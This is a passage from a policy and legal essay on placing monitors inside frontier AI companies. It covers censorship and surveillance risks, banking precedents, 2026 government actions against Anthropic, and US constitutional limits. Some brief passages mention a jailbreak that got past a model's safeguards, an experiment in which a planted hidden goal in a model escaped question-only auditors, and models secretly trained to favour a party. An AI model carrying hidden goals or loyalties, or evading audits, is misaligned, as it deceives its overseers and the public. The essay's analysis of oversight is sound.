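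Some Democrats do want an agency like this. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, campaigned for one that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. Sacks's claim that such an agency would move from safety to censorship is his own inference, and the FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat co-wrote, confines its monitors to catastrophic risk. But his claim has a precedent. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, recall that the Biden administration pressed social media platforms to remove posts it considered misinformation, while a senior aide mused about making the platforms liable for them. The administration did this without stationing anyone at the platforms. A federal appeals court called the pressure unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked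 standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

Surveillance is a more direct risk of embedding. Huddleston and DeHaven worry that a federal stake in an AI company could let the government get data on citizens that it could not otherwise obtain. A monitor who reads logs raises the same problem, because the logs may contain people's conversations with a model. Companies keep some of this data for safety reasons. Anthropic, for example, requires customer data from its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. A law could deny all monitors access to customer data, as Anthropic does with METR, but a monitor investigating misuse of a model might need to see what users had typed.

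Leicht's comparison with China concerns the Communist Party's presence inside companies. Chinese law requires companies to support party organisations on their premises, and party rules call for one wherever at least three members work. In 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1% stake in a main subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and got a board seat. These arrangements let the party permanently observe a company and influence its affairs, and the company has no independent court to turn to if the party asks for too much.

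American bank examiners also work permanently inside private firms, and few people compare them to party officials. Their remit is limited, their powers are published, and a bank can sue their agency. The comparison with China is therefore unfair to a monitor who works under similar limits. It fits better when an official can privately raise any subject on behalf of a president who controls the company's other business with the government.

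### Bank supervisors and unpopular customers

Banking, the usual model for embedded monitoring, has had this problem. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that let fraudulent merchants take money from people's accounts. The department sent more than 50 subpoenas, and one North Carolina bank paid $1.2 million to settle a claim that it had ignored signs of fraud. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, had published a list of merchants it associated with high risk. The list put payday lenders and sellers of guns and ammunition alongside Ponzi schemes.

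Lenders and gun dealers complained that banks were closing the accounts of law-abiding businesses. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department said in 2017 that the operation was over. How much of this officials intended is still disputed. The FDIC's inspector general concluded in 2015 that the agency had played an inconsequential role in the operation and had not used the list to target banks, though some bankers had read it as a warning. When the FDIC settled a lawsuit with payday lenders in 2019, it conceded that certain employees had acted against its policies.

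A less famous case is better evidence against supervisors. Some banks used to make short-term loans against customers' expected tax refunds, which was legal. The FDIC's inspector general reported in 2016 that agency officials had pressed three banks to stop making these loans, although the agency had never issued a formal rule against them. A bank has good reason to heed such pressure because its supervisor rates its management, and a poor rating can raise its insurance premiums and obstruct a merger.

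Supervisors could justify some of this pressure by citing "reputation risk", the risk that bad publicity, whether true or not, would cost a bank customers or money. The concern has some basis, since a rumour can start a bank run. But any unpopular customer brings some risk of bad publicity, so an examiner who disliked a lawful business could nearly always find a reason to object to it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told its examiners to stop assessing reputation risk in March 2025. The FDIC took a similar step, the Federal Reserve followed in June, and in August Trump ordered regulators to remove the concept from their guidance.

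Secrecy made the pressure harder to resist. Federal rules generally forbid banks to publish what their examiners tell them. In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC wrote to about two dozen banks asking them to pause, or not to begin, cryptocurrency business. The public saw these letters only after a lawsuit backed by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. An AI regime that copied the confidentiality of bank supervision would have the same weakness. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is safer in this respect because METR is free to publish what it learns there.

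The law limits this kind of pressure. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), citing the risk to their reputations. The NRA alleged that she had also met privately with executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others, but may not coerce a company into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. To tell persuasion from coercion, the Court considered the official's words and tone, her authority over the company, whether the company perceived a threat,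 and whether she had mentioned consequences.

An official stationed in an AI company would plainly have authority over it, which makes a casual remark easier to treat as a threat. The company would still have to prove what the official had said, and be willing to sue its own supervisor. *Vullo* also protects only speech, so it would not help a company whose supervisor wanted it to lower its prices for government customers. And the NRA has had little practical benefit from the ruling, since an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo herself was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

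### How Washington treated AI companies in 2026

The most serious dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, and Judge Rita Lin set out its history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

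On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

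Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She accepted that the department may buy from whomever it likes, but these measures went far beyond declining to buy. The whole rationale for the measures was in a four-page memo dated after the president and Hegseth had announced them. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin cited Vullo in rejecting the government's argument that a contract dispute involves no protected speech.

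The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. The second law covers risks from "any person", while the one before Lin covers only an "adversary". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the ruling may let the government use this power against domestic companies whose terms of use conflict with its needs. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).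 Two courts have therefore disagreed about whether much the same conduct was retaliation.

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate". There is a case for secrecy, since attackers could learn from a published test what the agency considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. But a company can't know the threshold in advance, and the order gives it no right it could enforce in court.

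The scheme may also not be fully voluntary. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days and that the White House shortened the period after industry and Sacks objected. It also cites an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations who expected the leading companies to take part, if only to avoid something more intrusive. Companies already gave weight to the government's wishes without a formal order. People familiar with the talks told CNBC that, before the executive order came out, Anthropic had informed the European Commission that it needed American permission to share its Mythos model.

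On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers, which are outside the scheme, to send Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Such a letter tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. The letter barred any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it switched both models off for everyone.

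Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. It said the technique had revealed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, and the government published no evidence that could be used to check its account. Sacks, who would warn in November about officials approving models, defended the administration the next day and said it was up to Anthropic to act next.

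Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. In the version Freedom Bunker quotes, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Lutnick also set conditions, which Anthropic accepted. The executive order had disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing, but within a month a commercial model was back on sale because an official had approved it.

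### Would monitors have helped?

Officials acted in all of these cases without a resident monitor, using contracts, export law and the companies' reluctance to annoy them. Critics can reply that a government willing to do this should not get more access, and one detail of the Pentagon case supports them. On 27 February Amodei sent his staff a memo accusing the department of spreading lies. A news site obtained and published it, and the government then used it in court as evidence that it could not trust the company. A government monitor with a login to Anthropic's chat system could have read the memo the day Amodei sent it, without waiting for a leak.

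Leicht draws the opposite lesson. He expects that after the next incident someone in the White House will want to send people into a laboratory. If there is no good way to do that, he expects officials to use export controls again, send in the NSA or demand information under the Defense Production Act. Monitors would give them a less destructive option. The June directive is the strongest evidence for this view. If Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, an expert who already knew the model could have told Commerce within a day or two that it was minor, and hundreds of millions of people would have kept their access.

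But Anthropic says American officials helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Either the people who wrote the letter did not learn what those officials knew, or they were not persuaded by it. A resident monitor would know more than those testers did, but would have the same difficulty informing or persuading the people who make the decisions.

Better information would probably have changed even less in February. Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has it, and the government largely dropped the argument but kept the designations. According to Lin, officials wanted to make an example of a critic, while according to the appeals court, they objected to a contract term. A monitor's report on who could access the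 model would not have addressed either motive.

Monitors might prevent some orders that officials issue by mistake, but they would do little to restrain officials who want to punish a company or win a negotiation. This is a reason for monitors to report only findings about particular dangers, rather than send the government everything they see. The Amodei memo had no bearing on whether a model was safe, so a well-designed scheme would never have sent it to the Pentagon.

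Monitors could also protect the public from the government. Dillingham and colleagues worry about secret loyalties, hidden training that makes a model favour one person or institution. The executive branch has less incentive to look for loyalty to itself than for loyalty to a company or a foreign state. Without being asked, a company might even train a model to favour the executive branch, hoping for a contract or a faster approval. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors who had the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data found the goal, but auditors who could only put questions to the model did not. A monitor who can see how a company trains its models is therefore more likely than most outside testers to discover a secret loyalty, though the discovery protects the public only if the monitor can report it to someone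 other than the official who wanted it.

### Which safeguards would work?

Leicht's main safeguard is to use private monitors as a buffer, which would have kept Amodei's memo away from officials unless they asked the monitor for it. The buffer works less well if the monitors come to depend on the government. Leicht suggests that federal agencies might later hire the evaluators, or turn some into federally funded research centres, and he imagines the White House asking them to check compliance with what he calls its secret framework. An evaluator that depends on federal contracts would find it hard to refuse a request outside its remit, so officials could work through it, as the regulator in Vullo allegedly did through private insurers.

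A statute could strengthen the buffer by listing what a monitor may pass to the government and forbidding officials to ask for anything else. These rules would add to whatever limits the Constitution places on searches and compelled disclosure. The monitor's remit would have to be narrow, and not everyone who wants more oversight accepts that. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to leaving reviews to intelligence agencies and wants independent institutes to do them, but she would have the institutes examine threats to "information integrity" as well as security risks. She means this to protect the public, but Sacks expects officials to use a similar category for censorship. A scheme confined to catastrophic harm, with an explicit ban on judging a model's lawful opinions, would answer his objection much better.

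The reach of even a narrow remit depends on how officials and courts interpret it. "Reputation risk" began as a concern about the soundness of banks. The appeals court let "supply chain risk" cover a domestic company's terms of use, and Commerce justified the June directive on national security grounds. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the appeals judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because the case concerned national security. To confine officials, a law would have to define its terms tightly enough to leave them little ambiguity to exploit.

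Requiring written findings protects less against abuse than it appears to. The law that Hegseth used in the case before Lin already required him to consult officials, decide in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notify Congress. He made the written determination and sent Congress the letters, but nothing in the record, including the letters, described which less intrusive measures the department had considered. The findings did help later, because their lack of detail gave Lin evidence that the stated reasons were not the real ones. But the appeals court treated the department's failure to follow the procedures required by the second law as a harmless error. A procedure will not deter officials if they can skip it and still win in court.

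Court review before a halt would protect companies better. Anthropic won a temporary order from Lin on 26 March, about a month after the president's announcement. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported that the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation in April. Lin's final ruling took six months. The June directive ended after 18 days, too soon for a normal lawsuit to have helped. A company that loses its newest model for three weeks has suffered most of the damage by the time a judge hears the case. On this point, the bill that Anthropic circulated, which requires court review first, protects companies better than the FRONTIER Act, which would let them go to court only after an order.

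If AI agents were attacking other companies' computers, officials might need to act within hours, before a judge could rule. A law could allow an emergency order that lapsed after a few days unless a court extended it, a much shorter period than the 45 days in the FRONTIER Act. Any delay in getting an extension would then end the order rather than prolong it. The deadline would be useful even with judges who tend to defer to the government on security, because officials would at least have to show them some evidence.

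Dillingham and colleagues want an evaluator outside the executive branch. Congress would create a technical team, either in one of its existing agencies or by reviving its Office of Technology Assessment, to test models that the government uses and report to Congress and, where possible, the public. Their proposal covers only model testing, but embedded monitors could also send each report to Congress and the Commerce Department at the same time. That would make it harder for officials to hide an inconvenient finding or quote only the parts that suited them. Congress is a better check when the president's opponents control it, as they will from January. But its members may also have political demands of their own, and the censorship Sacks predicts would begin with such demands.

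A private monitor that depends on federal money offers little protection against the executive itself, and neither does a requirement to write down reasons. Prior court approval and reporting to Congress offer more, but they mainly restrain orders and the misuse of the monitor's reports. They don't stop an official from mentioning a company's pending chip licence in a friendly conversation about its terms of use. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes Michael repeating the Pentagon's charge on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, while their price was falling. He needed neither a monitor nor a new order to do this. The best answer to private pressure is to let both the company and the monitor publish any request that goes beyond the monitor's remit. In banking, secrecy rules largely prevent such disclosure, and even where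 it is allowed, a company that wants its next licence may prefer to keep quiet.

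## Would mandatory monitors be constitutional in the United States?

If Congress made monitors compulsory, at least one developer would probably sue. xAI has already challenged two states' AI laws in court. A developer could argue that a monitor's access is an unreasonable search, that the law takes its property without compensation, that it forces the company to speak, or that it gives public power to a private body. None of these arguments applies to METR's role at Anthropic, because Anthropic agreed to it and these parts of the Constitution restrain only the government. Congress has passed no monitoring law for AI, so predictions have to rest on cases from other industries, which involved a plumbing firm, a junkyard, motels and a strawberry nursery.

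### Searches of business premises

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of workplaces as well as homes. In September 1975 a federal safety inspector asked to look round the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The inspector had no warrant, so the firm's president, Bill Barlow, refused to let him past the customer area. Congress had authorised inspectors to enter any workplace without a warrant, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Barlow in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (1978). The Court thought this authority left officials in the field almost free to choose whom to search and when.

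Under *Barlow's*, an inspector can still get a warrant without suspecting a violation, as long as the agency picked the business under a neutral plan, and can get it without warning the owner. Another part of the decision is a bigger problem for monitors. Employees may report what they see at work, and the government may use it, but hiring them doesn't open the staff areas to officials. So describing a monitor's access as "employee-like" would not exempt it from the Fourth Amendment.

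Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' details, keep them for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused risked arrest on the spot and up to six months in jail. Motel owners challenged the ordinance and won 5–4 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The majority held that owners must have an opportunity for precompliance review, meaning a chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The rule applies to most inspection programmes, as Little explained in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required for most government inspection*.

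The review can be simple. An officer can issue a short subpoena without suspecting wrongdoing, and if the owner objects, an administrative law judge (an official who hears disputes within an agency) can rule on the objection. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought that inspecting a hotel's guest register was plainly reasonable without such review. Reading a company's internal messages is far more intrusive, so even a judge who agreed with him about hotels might hesitate to approve monitors.

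Congress probably couldn't avoid the Fourth Amendment by using private monitors. In Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules under which private railroads tested their workers for drugs and alcohol. It applied the Amendment even to tests that the rules allowed but didn't require, because the government had encouraged them and wanted the results. A law that forced a developer to admit an IVO and sent the IVO's reports to the Commerce Department would involve the government at least as much.

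### Could AI become a "closely regulated" industry?

Some businesses get less protection from warrantless searches. In 1982 police entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a New York law that let them inspect vehicle dismantlers without a warrant. Burger had neither the licence nor the record book that the law required. The officers checked serial numbers against a police computer and found that some of his vehicles and parts were stolen.

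In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a warrantless search, reasoning that owners in a "closely regulated" industry can expect little privacy from inspectors. Even in such an industry, the government must have a substantial interest at stake and must need to inspect without warrants. The law must also limit inspectors' discretion about as well as a warrant would. New York's highest court later rejected this exception under the state's own constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992), so a New York monitoring law would face a stricter test than a federal one.

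By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognized only four industries as "closely regulated": liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. In *Patel* it refused to add hotels. It found that running a hotel was not inherently dangerous and that the rules on licences, taxes and clean linen were much like those for other businesses.

Supporters of AI monitoring can point to the stone-quarry case, Donovan v. Dewey (1981), in which the U.S. Supreme Court said it would be absurd if an industry as dangerous as nuclear power could never be subject to warrantless inspections simply because its regulation was new. New York's junkyard law was also fairly new when the Court upheld it, since legislators had passed it in 1973 and added the inspections in 1979. But the Court also relied on at least 140 years of similar rules for junk shops, and frontier AI has no comparable history of regulation.

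A developer would reply that it needs no licence, has few federal duties specific to AI, and sells a product that, like a hotel room, is harmless until somebody misuses it. The Hugging Face attack weakens the last point because nobody ordered it. The Court also worried in *Patel* that an exception broad enough to cover hotels would cover almost every business. That concern is weaker if the monitoring law covers only the few largest developers.

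Lower courts still disagree about how far the exception goes. A Kansas kennel owner had to admit inspectors within 30 minutes of their arrival, and the Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the case back for a decision on whether the business was closely regulated at all. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the court's factors include the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules are, and whether other jurisdictions have similar ones. Business groups want a narrow test. In its brief in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, a case brought by a car-hire company, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls a broad exception a new threat to companies' Fourth Amendment rights.

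The dispute closest to embedded monitoring is over Maine's requirement that lobstermen carry a GPS device that tracks their boats around the clock. In April, the Cato Institute and the legal centre of a small-business federation supported a challenge to the requirement. Cato's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2026) brief asked the Supreme Court to treat the device as a physical trespass by the government. The Liberty Justice Center's *Thompson v. Wilson* brief argued that even in closely regulated industries, owners should get precompliance review, a chance to contest a search before submitting to it. If the Court accepted that argument, classifying AI as a closely regulated industry would help the government much less.

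Frontier AI development probably isn't closely regulated today. A thorough statute with registration, compulsory records and incident reports could change that. A law that only required monitoring would have more difficulty, because in *Patel* the Court commended Los Angeles for not claiming that its inspection ordinance alone made hotels closely regulated. Drafters of such a law would be safer providing precompliance review, which adds little burden, than relying on the exception for closely regulated industries.

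### Why banks and reactors are different

A national bank needs a charter and a reactor needs a licence, and both come with inspection. In a case about a gun dealer, the Supreme Court reasoned that someone who accepts a federal licence knows that officials will inspect his records and stock. In *Barlow's*, it said that such businesses in effect consent to the restrictions placed on them. This consent is somewhat fictional, since the only alternative is another line of work, but judges have relied on it for decades. An AI developer has not consented even in this sense, because it needs nobody's permission to train a model.

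Congress could make supervision a condition of training large models, as Wills's scheme does. That would be much easier to defend constitutionally than a bare order to admit monitors. Libertarians would like it even less because it is more intrusive, but existing doctrine gives the government a reason to choose it. Registration might be a tolerable compromise, because officials would have no discretion to turn away a developer that filed a form and accepted monitoring.

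### Property and the right to keep people out

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A California regulation let union organisers enter farms to talk to workers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Cedar Point Nursery, a strawberry plant grower, complained that organisers had come without notice in 2015 and harassed its staff, according to *Supreme Court Invalidates California Regulation Requiring Agricultural Employers to Allow Union Organizers*. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the state had taken the growers' right to exclude people and had to pay for it, however short or occasional the visits.

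An embedded monitor would be on site far more often than the organisers were. But the majority made exceptions that considerably help the case for monitoring. A search that the Fourth Amendment allows is not a taking, so a law that survived the search objection would also overcome much of this one. The government may also require access as a condition of a permit, licence or registration, if the access relates to the risk and is roughly proportionate to it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, and his examples included inspections of nuclear material.

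Justice Breyer, dissenting, doubted that these exceptions would be workable. Legal Planet's *Supreme Court Finds California Labor Access Regulation Works Unconstitutional Taking of Private* agrees with him that many common environmental and health inspections may now be open to challenge. The Regulatory Review's *Applying the Takings Clause to Regulatory Access* (2021) suggests that Roberts may have meant to separate access for officials from access for private parties with a role in regulation. That distinction would hurt an IVO, because it is a private party.

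The purpose of the visit probably matters more than who employs the visitor. Roberts objected that the organisers' access had nothing to do with any benefit the growers received or any risk they posed to the public. An IVO's access would be directly related to the risk posed by the developer it monitors.

The harder issue is whether permission to train a model is a benefit that the government may attach conditions to. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special privilege, and contrasted raisins, "a healthy snack", with dangerous pesticides. The government would argue that frontier models resemble pesticides. A court would want evidence of this, most obviously from the summer's incidents.

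If a court ruled that mandatory monitors were a taking, the government might not owe much. The Takings Clause generally requires the government to pay for a taking but doesn't forbid it, and how long an intrusion lasts affects only the amount owed. Fair rent for two desks in San Francisco would be trivial compared with any frontier developer's budget.

### Trade secrets as property

A developer's secrets are worth far more than its office space. Pesticide makers had to give test data to the Environmental Protection Agency before they could sell their products. When Congress let the agency use one company's data to assess rivals' products, and publish some of it, Monsanto sued. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken that property depended on what it had promised. From 1972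 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as secret, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. Data that Monsanto submitted later had no such protection, because the company knew the new terms and accepted them in return for the right to sell pesticides.

Under this rule, a developer has a weak claim if a monitoring law states plainly who may see its secrets, and for what purpose, before it hands anything over. The claim becomes strong if the law promises confidentiality and a later administration publishes the material or passes it to a competitor. The strength of a claim over secrets developed before the law existed is less certain. On California's training-data law, Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that developers who built their systems years earlier had no warning that they would have to reveal anything.

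That California law, AB 2013, led to the first ruling on the subject for AI. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics. xAI sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend it. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that he accepted that dataset details could in theory be trade secrets, but found xAI's complaint too general and abstract. xAI had not shown that its datasets or methods were more sensitive than its competitors', according to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, which didn't help xAI's argument.

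The ruling gives supporters of monitoring only limited help. It came early in the case, and a summary reveals much less than a monitor would see. On the other hand, a monitor who keeps a trade secret confidential preserves most of its value, which publication can destroy. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to tell the state the ingredients of each brand, largely because the state could then publish them.

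### When may the government make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. A monitor who reads existing documents doesn't compel anyone to say anything, but a law that makes a company write or publish something raises a First Amendment problem.

Courts are most lenient toward laws that require businesses to state plain facts in their advertising. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to mention the costs. Under the ruling, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't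 too burdensome.

NIFLA v. Becerra (2018) showed how narrow this category can be. California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court found that the centres would probably win their challenge, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than their own and the subject was controversial.

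Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California are closer to AI oversight. In X Corp. v. Bonta, the court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report to the state how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because in its view this forced the companies to give opinions on contested political subjects. In NetChoice v. Bonta, it blocked a duty to write assessments of how online services might harm children. The court treated this duty as compelled speech even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential.

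A developer could cite NetChoice to challenge a duty to assess its own catastrophic risks. The government would answer that the chance of a model helping someone make a pathogen is a technical matter, unlike the harm a child might suffer from reading something. This answer seems right for test results but is less convincing for a statement that a risk is "acceptable", which is a judgement that experts dispute.

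Court rulings on AI laws have depended heavily on what the laws regulate. Federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because they could deter parody and satire (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). Bernal, however, accepted that AB 2013 gives consumers information that could help them decide whether to trust a model. xAI also sued Colorado over its AI Act on 9 April (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). AB 2013 is modest, but Sokhansanj thought xAI's suit against it was worth following as a preview of later constitutional arguments (*xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026).

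Monitors have an advantage here over self-assessment, because they write their own reports and the company doesn't have to say anything it disagrees with. The FRONTIER Act loses part of this advantage by requiring the developer to post a redacted copy of the IVO's report on its own website. A developer could object to being made to publish someone else's criticism of it. If the Commerce Department published the report instead, readers would get the same information and the objection would mostly disappear.

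### Private monitors with public power

Congress can't simply hand the power to govern an industry to a private body. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for everyone else. The Court objected particularly to letting some companies regulate their competitors. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google controlled an AI standards body whose rules bound smaller developers, that body would invite the same objection.

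Private bodies may still assist an agency that stays in charge. FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025) concerned a fund that pays for phone and internet service in poor and rural areas. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set what telecoms carriers must pay. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement six to three because the company only advises the commission, which makes the decision.

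A case about FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, shows where a private body's assistance to a regulator can go too far. FINRA began fast-track proceedings to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities. The expulsion would have taken effect before review by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that oversees FINRA, and a broker can hardly do business without membership. In Alpine Securities v. FINRA (2024), a divided federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that the SEC had to review the expulsion before it took effect, but the court let the rest of FINRA's proceedings continue.

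The rules for monitors that only investigate are less settled. Congress had a private authority police drugs and safety in horse racing, under the Federal Trade Commission. In 2024, one federal appeals court ruled that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional, and another refused to block the authority. In June 2025, the Supreme Court told both courts to reconsider in light of its decision in *Consumers' Research*.

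The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids the constitutional problem because it leaves any decision to restrict a model to the Secretary of Commerce. An amendment that required an IVO's approval before release would create a risk. If a refusal took effect at once, a private body could keep a product off the market before any official reviewed the decision, much as FINRA tried to do with Alpine.

### An example: two monitors and the company's messages

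Suppose Congress passed a law whose only provision required every developer above a spending threshold to give two Commerce Department monitors an office and continuous read access to its internal messages, and to pay a large fine for each day it refused.

A court would call the monitoring a search and would probably object first to the fine, which starts before anyone neutral has heard the company's objections. The law could instead have the department issue each developer a one-year written order naming the systems the monitors may read. The developer could contest the order, or any later addition to it, without paying a penalty during the case, but would have to preserve its messages until the case ended. The Supreme Court suggested something similar in *Patel*, saying that police who feared tampering could guard a hotel's register until a hearing.

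The words "internal messages" are a bigger weakness. A company's chat system contains failed safety tests but also salary disputes, legal advice, plans for lobbying Congress and staff members' opinions of the president. In a footnote to *Barlow's*, the Court said the limits of a search matter particularly when it involves documents, and refused to let inspectors read, without a warrant, any record they thought relevant. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that would have made Airbnb hand over data on its listings every month, because he knew of no precedent for collecting business records on that scale without a more specific reason.

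Mandatory monitors also raise a free speech question. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made charities give California the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential, because the state was collecting far more information than it needed. A developer's staff could similarly argue that they might stop writing messages about politics if officials could read them.

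A better law would therefore cover only the channels in which staff discuss training, testing, security and the internal use of models. It would exclude legal advice, personnel matters and lobbying, and would require a separate order before monitors read users' conversations. Hans (2018) warned in *Curing Administrative Search Decay* that regulators were obtaining more data than ever about individuals from companies such as Uber and Airbnb in the name of oversight, and chatbot logs are usually more revealing than records of taxi journeys.

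These limits would make monitors less likely to come across problems that nobody suspected, because they could read fewer channels. Staff could also move awkward conversations to the excluded channels. The law could partly offset these losses by forbidding staff to make safety decisions there and letting monitors apply for wider access when they suspect that staff have done so. But a court would find it hardest to accept the broad, unplanned exposure that makes embedding valuable.

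Continuous access needs its own justification, since a judge may ask why quarterly inspections wouldn't be enough. In Dewey, the Court approved a scheme that required at least four inspections a year, which is far less access than a permanent login would give. Congress could strengthen the case for continuous access by holding hearings and recording specific reasons in the statute, such as the internal use of unreleased models and the speed at which agents can do damage.

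Prosecutors should also not be able to use the monitors to avoid the requirements for a criminal search. *Burger* allows inspectors to report crimes they happen to discover. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Texas refused to issue an administrative warrant for a workplace immigration raid, because such a warrant requires less evidence than a criminal one (Inside Privacy's *U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of* describes the ruling). A clause barring monitors from searching at a prosecutor's request would prevent the same objection.

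The property problems are easier to fix. The department could pay rent for the office or tie access to registration. It could also do without the office, since the rule in *Cedar Point* concerns physical entry and the monitors can read messages from anywhere. The statute should also forbid monitors to pass secrets to competitors and provide compensation to the developer if they do. If Congress used private monitors instead of officials, it would need to confine them to reading and reporting, as the FRONTIER Act mostly does.

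The one-sentence version would probably fail under the Fourth Amendment. The revised version has a good chance of being upheld, particularly with registration, though no court has yet approved standing access to a company's internal conversations outside chartered or licensed industries.

### The European Union's powers

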